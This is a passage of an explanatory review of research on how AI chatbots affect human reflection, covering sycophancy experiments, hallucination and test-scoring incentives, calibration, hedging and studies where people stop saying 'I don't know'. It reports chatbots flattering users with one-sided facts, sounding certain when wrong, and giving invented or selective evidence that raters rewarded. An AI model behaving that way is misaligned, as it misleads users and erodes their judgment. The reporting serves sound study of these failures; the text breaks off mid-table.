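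These results also qualify the point that Singh and colleagues take from the study. Chatbot users spent longer on answers that matched their views, about 117 seconds against 79, but people using web search also favoured their own side, clicking on an average of 4.5 like-minded articles and 3.3 opposing ones. The study has no common measure for comparing how selective the two groups were in their reading.

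People may ask narrower questions in a chat because an empty box gives them little idea of what else there is. A gardener who has never heard of growing vegetables without digging, for example, is unlikely to ask about it. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people who searched a catalogue of live events with only a chatbot took longer and chose worse than people with ordinary filters. They had to write queries based on what they believed the catalogue held, and the results reflected those beliefs. People who had both tools did about as well as those with filters alone.

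### Does agreement make people more certain?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured certainty directly, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four LLMs. Participants rated their position and how sure they were of it, then talked to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was instructed to agree with them became more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect.

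People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot because it validated them, but their attitudes shifted because of its one-sided selection of facts. Removing the compliments would therefore not remove the problem, since a dry reply can still mention only the evidence on the user's side.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in personal quarrels. In three experiments, 2,405 people either responded to scenarios or discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. After a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

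Both sets of experiments exaggerate the difference that an ordinary chatbot makes. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a model told to be sycophantic with one told not to be, so their results don't show how using a chatbot compares with using no AI. Rathje and colleagues did test standard models, which had no effect on political attitudes.

People may not notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them. In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, participants could tell when the chatbot opposed them, but they rated the one on their side as scarcely more biased than the neutral one. People do notice sycophancy when it is strong enough. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that they rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). Mild sycophancy is more worrying for reflection because a user may take it for an independent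 opinion.

#### Why agreement can mislead a careful person

Some researchers argue that even perfect reasoning does not protect users from a chatbot that agrees with them. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model of an "ideal Bayesian", an imaginary person who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. This person suggests an idea, the chatbot supports it, and the person returns with a bolder version. The person can become more and more confident in the idea even though it is false.

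Suppose the student with the broken program is 60% sure that the division is at fault, which is odds of 3 to 2. He asks a chatbot whether he is right, and it says yes. He assumes it is three times as likely to say yes when he is right as when he is wrong, so he multiplies his odds by three, to 9 to 2, or 82%. He asks again in different words, gets another yes and, by the same calculation, reaches 93%. If the chatbot would have said yes in any case, neither reply was evidence, and he should still be 60% sure.

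Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a related idea with 557 people. They adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by trying other sets. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and try sets like 8, 10, 12 that fit their guess. Each success makes them surer, but only a set that doesn't fit their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is too narrow.

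In the new version, AI agents supplied the examples. People who got examples from an unmodified GPT model rarely found the rule and became more confident, much like people whose model was told to confirm their guesses. People who got unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. The model's examples could all be accurate and still keep people from finding the rule. This is the clearest experimental support for Singh and colleagues' argument about agreement, because it shows a chatbot removing a reason for doubt while people are still looking for the answer. But the researchers chose an unusual puzzle, in which confirming examples reveal very little about the rule.

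### Advice that pulls people back from their first leaning

The largest test of ordinary decisions had the opposite result. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money, forecasting profits and choosing how much to save. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of the decisions, but not others, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

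The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat. They should have ended up further apart if agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

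Sycophancy did affect participants' choices. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the option they already leaned towards, it gave even more arguments for that option, and people's choices converged less. But their choices were still no further apart than those made without AI. People also found this chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies would gain little by making their models much more agreeable.

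Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the advice despite its slant. If 38% of the considerations go against a person's leaning, some of them may be new to that person. People who expect a chatbot to be agreeable can also discount its agreement, as the student could have done by not multiplying his odds. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation.

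The experiment is a strong reason to doubt that everyday sycophancy traps people in their opinions, but it is weaker evidence about opinions they care about. Few people have a stake in a hypothetical company's future earnings, so they can easily give up a first guess, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a sister has a reason to want the chatbot's support. Three minutes is also too short for the spiral in the Bayesian model, which takes repeated exchanges.

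The chats made people more confident that they had decided well. On questions with a correct answer, some of this confidence was justified, because accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Preferences have no correct answer to check that confidence against. So a chatbot can move people away from their first idea and still leave them with less doubt.

### Is being persuaded a kind of reflection?

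A chatbot can also argue against a user's view. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Their follow-up, *Just the Facts*, found that the effect depended on the model's use of facts and evidence.

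This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI answers can only reinforce what people think. The conversations created the conflict that Singh and colleagues fear losing, and many participants didn't explain it away. The chatbot replied within seconds to a person's particular reasons, which a book or web page answering conspiracy theorists in general cannot do.

However, people can change their minds without reflecting, which by Dewey's definition requires considering the grounds for a belief. One participant might compare the chatbot's evidence with their own and find theirs weaker. Another might decide that the machine knows best and drop the theory as uncritically as they accepted it. Both would report believing the theory less. The second person is better off without the false belief, but its replacement is correct only by accident, as Dewey said of unexamined beliefs in general.

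Facts mattered in the follow-up, but that doesn't settle which of these happened, since people can weigh facts or just be impressed by them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries that stressed benefits and summaries that stressed harms both moved people, so at least some readers took the side they happened to receive. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their chats worked by making people deliberate. People who chatted for longer or whose chatbot asked them more questions did not move further from their leanings. The information the chatbot gave mattered instead, including how many opposing arguments and objective facts it mentioned.

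A better test is whether people can judge the next claim without help. MIT Media Lab researchers tested this with 67 participants in three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged a new set alone. The paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, reports that the conversations improved judgments of the discussed items, but that by the fourth week participants had become less accurate on the new ones. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the chatbot did harm, but the participants evidently had not learned to judge news better on their own.

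## Why do AI answers sound confident, and does the wording change what people believe?

Someone who gets only one answer has little to judge it by except how it sounds. Singh and colleagues offered little evidence that confident wording discourages readers from suspending judgment. But other researchers have tested how often models decline to answer and how readers respond to different wordings.

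"Confidence" can mean three things here: the model's internal confidence (the probability it gives an answer), the certainty its wording expresses, and how sure the reader feels. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a village bridge opened. The model gives 1931 a probability of 40% and spreads the rest over other years, but it writes "The bridge opened in 1931", without expressing any doubt. The reader takes this to mean there was no uncertainty and feels 90% sure of the date.

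### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. AI researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The rules of spelling appear constantly in the training text, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The model learns that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones. At this stage, its error rate should be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in an even mix of true ones and random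 false ones. They derive a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring AI tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average score whenever p is above 0, even if the model picks a birthday at random.

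A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the examiner sets L at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should then answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but one that is 70% likely to be right should say "I don't know", since its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

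Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe the same rule as a reward. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, then a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Answering therefore scores higher than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the scoring in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and say "I don't know" when it is unsure and mistakes would be serious.

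In a review of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6.

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on whether errors are penalized. On a set of obscure factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of them. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

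The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much test scores affect the models companies release. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on tests the whole field shares. A company can still train a model to abstain and accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

### How human ratings shape the tone

Scoring explains why a model guesses, but it could guess and still add "I'm not sure". The lack of such a hedge probably has more to do with human ratings and the reward model, a second model that developers train to predict raters' choices.

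Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested one reward model, a type of model used to score replies during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, paired with different openings for the reply. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", scored 4.03 on average, while expressions of certainty scored 0.82 and expressions of doubt scored −1.86. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 model families, versions without this training hedged more often than they claimed certainty, and versions with it did the reverse.

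The researchers then looked at the human choices used to train reward models like this one. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty. But the difference in hedging was small, and people and models tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected the hedged answers because they were worse. The reward model test avoids this problem because the openings contained no answer to judge.

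Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models are still biased, and discusses overconfidence and sycophancy among the risks.

Length and detail can also make an answer sound confident. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), raters favour longer answers, and training on their ratings greatly amplifies this preference. The paper also cites a finding that models trained this way gave more convincing evidence for wrong answers, some of it invented or selective. Raters approved of the models' answers more, although the answers were hardly more correct. Adding "I might be wrong" to such an answer would do little to offset the invented evidence.

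Researchers disagree about how this training affects the confidence that models express. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites evidence that it makes models express high certainty even when they are wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that the training makes a model's internal probabilities less well calibrated but can improve the percentages the model gives when asked how sure it is. If so, a reader could sometimes judge an answer's reliability better by asking for a percentage than by relying on the answer's tone.

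### Do current models say when they don't know?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about facts such as the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and gave no answer unless they were consistent.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
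|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The published scores are the share of correct answers and that share minus the share of wrong answers. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction and may be off by about a percentage point.

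Three of the models nearly always answered, and two of those were wrong almost as often as they were right. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, its accuracy across all the questions rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered everything, it was right on about a quarter of the questions it had declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. So its "I don't know" was useful to the reader as a sign that a guess would probably be wrong.

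The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question. All four models abstained more as the penalty for mistakes rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model would have scored higher by never answering.

So the claim that LLMs give no explicit sign of uncertainty is now too broad, since some models often decline to answer. It still described how most of these models tended to behave in early 2026. The test cannot settle the matter because it does not measure hedging. It counts both "I think it was 1837" and "It was 1837" as answers. Its questions are also much more obscure than those most people ask, and all four companies have since released newer models.

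Tests that reward abstention are becoming more common. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report Anthropic published with the model in 2026. The report uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. By the formula above, this penalty makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident.

#### How good is a model's internal uncertainty?

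The safeguard works because a model often gives different answers when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. With GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 correct ones. But it cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, asked ten small models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers trained the models to predict their own accuracy and read the prediction from the models' internal activity, the correlation rose to 0.73.

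On topics unlike those used in training, however, the prediction mostly reflected how consistently a model chose the same option. One model's prediction was far too high on many medical questions that it consistently got wrong. A doctor using such a system would get a useful warning when the model's diagnoses varied, but false reassurance when it kept giving the same wrong one.

The improvement also does not show that the models had learned to tell users how sure they were, because the first estimates were in words and the later ones came from a measuring device inside the model. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, may do better.

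### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The researchers showed 301 Americans answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had given to exam and trivia questions. Each person judged how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct. The researchers measured internal confidence from the probabilities behind each answer, and participants could not see those probabilities.

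In the first experiment, people saw the models' ordinary explanations and generally thought the answers to the exam questions were more accurate than they were. The models' internal confidence was much closer to their real accuracy, and this difference between people and models is the calibration gap.

People also struggled to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The correct answer rated higher about 75% to 78% of the time using the models' internal confidence, but only about 59% to 60% of the time using people's ratings. The models therefore had information about their likely mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

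Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a mix of easy and hard ones, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually correct would expect a higher score. This objection is weaker against the second result, because people could have overrated the answers overall and still rated the wrong ones lower than the right ones.

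A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and whether they began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty. People trusted an answer more when it was worded more confidently and when it was longer, but the longer explanations made them no better at spotting mistakes. In general, then, the raters' preference for length trains chatbots to write in a way that makes readers more confident but no better at judging answers.

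Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. People mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they changed an answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

This fits Dewey's view that doubt is of little use without knowledge to draw on. Honest wording gave these participants a reason to keep looking for an answer but no further information to draw on.

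### Changing only the wording

To isolate the effect of a hedge, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and to look it up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements, which expressed neither, nearly 90% of the time, so a chatbot can sound certain just by not expressing doubt.

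In a longer game, three further groups played 50 rounds with an AI called Marvin and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin expressed certainty only about correct answers and doubt only about wrong ones, people made good decisions 97% of the time. A second group saw Marvin make five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds. Marvin's wording was accurate for the remaining 30, but this group still made good decisions only 86% of the time. A third group saw Marvin hedge five correct answers, and recovered to 98%.

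If this holds more widely, occasional false confidence does more lasting damage than occasional false modesty, because people find it harder to relearn what the AI's wording means. But each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. The game also gave people almost no information besides the wording.

In the larger early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw responses from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could also use any other source. For some groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the responses, chosen at random. Participants who saw "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

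Because the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. If people had rejected some of the AI's answers blindly, their accuracy would have stayed the same, since the AI was right half the time and each question had two possible answers. People must have become better at rejecting the wrong answers, whether by thinking, using what they already knew or checking other sources. This is some of the best evidence that wording can encourage reflection.

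The same hedge could do harm with a more accurate AI. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right and hedges on 20 at random. On average, 19 of the 20 hedged answers will be correct. A reader who rejects them all loses 19 good answers to avoid one bad one, and a reader who checks them all does a lot of work to find one error. As models become more accurate, hedges have to match the model's uncertainty more closely to be useful.

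Percentages look more precise than phrases, but Kim and colleagues cite research that even experts often misread them. They also cite an experiment in which people slowed down and thought more analytically when a system showed its uncertainty about house prices as a pattern of dots. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that models probably copy the human habit of choosing round numbers. A chatbot's "90%" may therefore partly reflect how often people write that number.

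#### When uncertainty cues backfire

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on where to show uncertainty in an AI's output. Some participants saw uncertainty marked on tokens, the words or parts of words a model produces one at a time, while others saw it marked on the whole output or on the relations within it.

Marking the tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors, possibly because they treated unmarked text as reliable, much as Zhou and colleagues' participants treated plain statements. The two broader cues left people less confident in their own final answers. This may or may not be a problem, depending on how good those answers were, since someone who is wrong should be less confident.

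People who saw the relation-level cues clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They said they had relied more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty, but they did not agree with it more often. They may have felt that the AI had already done the checking for them. Someone choosing between two medicines, for example, might see which step in the AI's reasoning is doubtful and discount it, but not look up whether the other steps are right.

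Citations can have a similar effect, because a link makes an answer look checked even if nobody opens it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the sources only weakly support the answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that in many cases a model should withhold a doubtful answer, because some users ignore warnings. They note that a model that was always wrong would still be perfectly calibrated if it always reported 0% confidence. But an "I don't know" leaves the reader with nothing to examine. A tentative guess with its reasons would give them a suggestion to test, which is how Dewey thought reflection proceeds.

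### Epistemia

Some researchers think that better wording would not solve the main problem. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which people rely on how plausible a text sounds instead of evaluating whether it is true. On this view, even a correct answer can cause epistemia, because the user gets it without exercising judgment.

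The paper also argues that LLMs have no internal means of verifying statements or maintaining beliefs, so they are not the kind of thing that could deserve trust. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating, because it cannot represent truth.

Quattrociocchi supports this with an experiment in which 50 people and six LLMs rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar ratings to people, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts and past events. The justifications are weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings, because a written justification, from a model or a person, may not describe the process that produced the judgment.

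The evidence on internal confidence also counts against the stronger claim. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the models' probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, and Kalai and colleagues could remove most of GPT-5's errors by comparing its answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Quattrociocchi could reply that these signals only measure how well an answer fits patterns in text. Yax and colleagues' results give him some support, since their models' confidence often followed consistency instead of truth. But a signal can be useful without amounting to knowledge, and people can reasonably trust one that has a good record.

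Accounts also differ on where epistemia occurs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* calls it a product of the system's architecture and denies that it is a psychological quirk, while Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. Architecture alone can't explain it, because two students could receive the same corrected line of code from the same chatbot, and one might paste it in while the other works out why it fixes the average. Only the first has relied on plausibility instead of judgment. People also accepted textbooks and experts uncritically long before chatbots existed, so showing that the problem is new would require evidence that people evaluate AI answers less than they evaluated those sources.

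Epistemia fits the experiments better as a description of some readers. People relied on plain statements as if they were certain, and trusted longer explanations that didn't help them find mistakes. The idea also explains why even a well-calibrated chatbot might not restore reflection. A reader who accepts "I'm 70% sure" as unquestioningly as the answer itself may be no more likely to check whether the answer is wrong.

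## Do people with AI still suspend judgment and check?

To find out whether AI makes people less likely to suspend judgment, researchers have to look at whether people ever hold off on accepting an AI's answer and whether they check it.

Suspended judgment is easiest to count when people say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured how often they still gave this reply when an AI was available. The reply almost disappeared, even though the AI was nearly always wrong.

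### Six questions about films

Every participant got the same six questions about details in films and could decline to answer any of them. One question asked the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and another asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would have little information and would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, invented answers almost every time. In one reply, it wrote that Monica drives an Alfa Romeo and is played by Monica Bellucci. The character actually drives a Toyota Aygo and is played by Paola Cortellesi.

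If an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may simply have learned the answer. The bad advice helped rule out that explanation, because what people learned here was mostly false.

In Study 1a, the researchers randomly assigned 314 people to answer either alone or with a button that sent the question to the AI. People without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and people with it on 6%. The tool failed to respond to about one request in ten, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with recorded replies from the same model, three for each question, and showed one at random to anyone who asked. Among the 310 participants in that study, the share was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

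Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. They counted blanks and random typing as suspended judgment, along with "I don't know", and counted hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers, so the measure is rough. Someone earning £0.30 who doesn't care about turtles might leave the box blank without AI and copy the AI's reply when it is available, without thinking about the question either time. Someone who writes "a boar, I think" has kept some of the doubt that Dewey valued, but still counts as having answered. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the gap remained when the researchers gave people a reason to care.

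### What happens when mistakes cost money?

In Study 2, half of the 812 participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Study 3, with 843 participants, dropped the confidence ratings in case they had encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payments at every question. Study 4, with 853 participants, was the same except that the AI's reply appeared automatically beside each question.

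| Study | Payments | "I don't know": without AI vs with AI | Correct: without AI vs with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% vs 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% vs 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% vs 1% | 28% vs 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% vs 2% | 33% vs 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% vs 2% | 28% vs 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% vs 8% | 27% vs 16% |
| 4 (AI reply always shown) | No | 35% vs 1% | 27% vs 7% |
| 4 (AI reply always shown) | Yes | 39% vs 7% | 27% vs 14% |

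The payments in Study 2 make it possible to put a price on answering too readily. This requires knowing whether "correct" means a share of all six questions or only of those that people attempted. The paper doesn't spell this out, but its analysis of correct answers keeps all 812 participants, and a share of attempted questions would be undefined for anyone who attempted none. So it is almost certainly a share of all six. Using the unrounded figures, people without AI got 33.4% right, declined 21.1% and got the other 45.5% wrong. Their average result per question was

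10 × 0.334 − 10 × 0.455 = −1.2 cents

People with AI got 17.3% right, declined 1.8% and got 80.9% wrong, which comes to

10 × 0.173 − 10 × 0.809 = −6.4 cents

With these payments, as with the one-point penalty in AI tests, people break even when they are right on 50% of the questions they answer. People without AI were right on 42% of the questions they chose to answer, and people with AI on 18%. Both groups therefore answered too often, and AI made the resulting losses about five times as large. Someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

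Lost caution explains only about half of the extra mistakes people made with AI. When there were no payments in Study 2, people made about 55 mistakes per 100 questions without AI and 89 with it. Of the 34 additional mistakes, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a correct answer, so using AI also led people away from answers they knew or could have worked out.

Many people seem to have copied nearly all of the AI's answers. Two of the 18 recorded replies contained an answer the researchers accepted (a green turtle and a white football kit), so someone who copied every reply would have got about 11% right at best. People with AI and no payments got between 7% and 11% right.

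Payments made people somewhat more careful. Out of six questions, the average number they asked the AI about fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. In Study 4, everyone was shown the AI's reply, yet payments still doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so. Some participants may instead have looked up the answers, and the researchers did not record whether they did. But if payments had led many people to use a search engine, the groups without AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't.

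Before Studies 2 to 4, the researchers had registered a more specific prediction that payments would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. The results did not support the second part in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, payments raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The relative increase was larger with AI, from about 2% to 8%, but 8% is still far below the 41% among people who had the same payments and no AI.

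Study 4 most closely resembles how people now encounter AI when they search the web, where a summary often appears whether or not they want one. Its results were much like those of Study 3, so AI can have this effect even when a person hasn't chosen to consult it.

### Do people lower their standards or just believe the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply, and they connect this effect with epistemia.

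Only Study 2 measured confidence. In that study, "I don't know" replies fell from 17% to 1% with AI. Without payments, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. With payments, it was 37.7 and 73.5. Press reports have mixed figures from different studies, but the fall from 44% to 3% comes from a study that didn't measure confidence.

A person who is 73.5% sure of an answer should give it if a mistake loses no more than a correct answer earns. People with AI may therefore have used the same confidence threshold as people without it, or even a stricter one, since those without AI answered most of the questions with far less confidence. If so, people with AI misjudged how likely the answer was to be right. Researchers could test this by comparing equally confident people with and without AI. If those with AI still decline to answer less often, their threshold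 is lower.

The distinction matters for reflection because someone with a lowered threshold has stopped caring whether they know, while someone with misplaced trust may still care. The second person could start saying "I don't know" again after learning that the AI invents details about films.

Misplaced trust on this scale would still be remarkable. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of research on advice, which found that people usually give advice too little weight. They typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when moving halfway would be more accurate. But on the film questions, participants often abandoned their own answer. They may have treated the AI more like a reference book than a second opinion.

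All five experiments used the same six questions, which were unusual because few people could answer them by thinking harder. People who didn't know the colour of a cartoon turtle could only guess, look it up or suspend judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be specific to films, but they have not tested another subject or an AI that is usually right, which is more common.

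### Cognitive surrender

Problems that people can solve by thinking are a better test of whether they stop thinking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the widget puzzle. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all.

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain. People can use it for cognitive offloading, handing over part of a task while still thinking about the whole, as an accountant does with a calculator. They can also fall into cognitive surrender, adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

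The participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. On a problem like the widget puzzle, the wrong answer would be 100 minutes.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, a third of them without AI. People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with AI were also more confident overall (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and those whose chatbot happened to be wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

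In the paper's Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot followed it about 80% of the time when it was wrong. Across all three studies, the figure was 73%. It was lower mainly because some people in Study 3 were given money and feedback to encourage them to be careful, and they followed wrong answers only 58% of the time. The 80% and 73% figures cover only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot, about half of those they saw.

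Following a wrong answer isn't always surrender, either. The faulty chatbot gave the answer most people find tempting, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it.

In the experiment, having access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all problems, and people consulted it on about 53% of them. If it made no difference on the rest, we can roughly estimate that consulting it turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27 times in 100. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

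The measure also gives little information about how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave classify a response as surrender if the person consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. Someone who looked carefully for a flaw in the explanation and found none would be counted the same way as someone who just pasted in the answer. Time spent on each problem, or notes on how people reached their answers, would separate these cases better.

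#### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. Without AI, they solved 32.6% of problems, compared with 46.9% for people who had no time limit. Those who had the time limit and regularly used the chatbot solved 71.3% of problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A correct chatbot therefore more than made up for the lack of time. However, people with the time limit didn't consult the chatbot more, although one would expect them to if surrender were mainly a way of saving time.

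In Study 3, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. Each person also had one problem without AI for comparison.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
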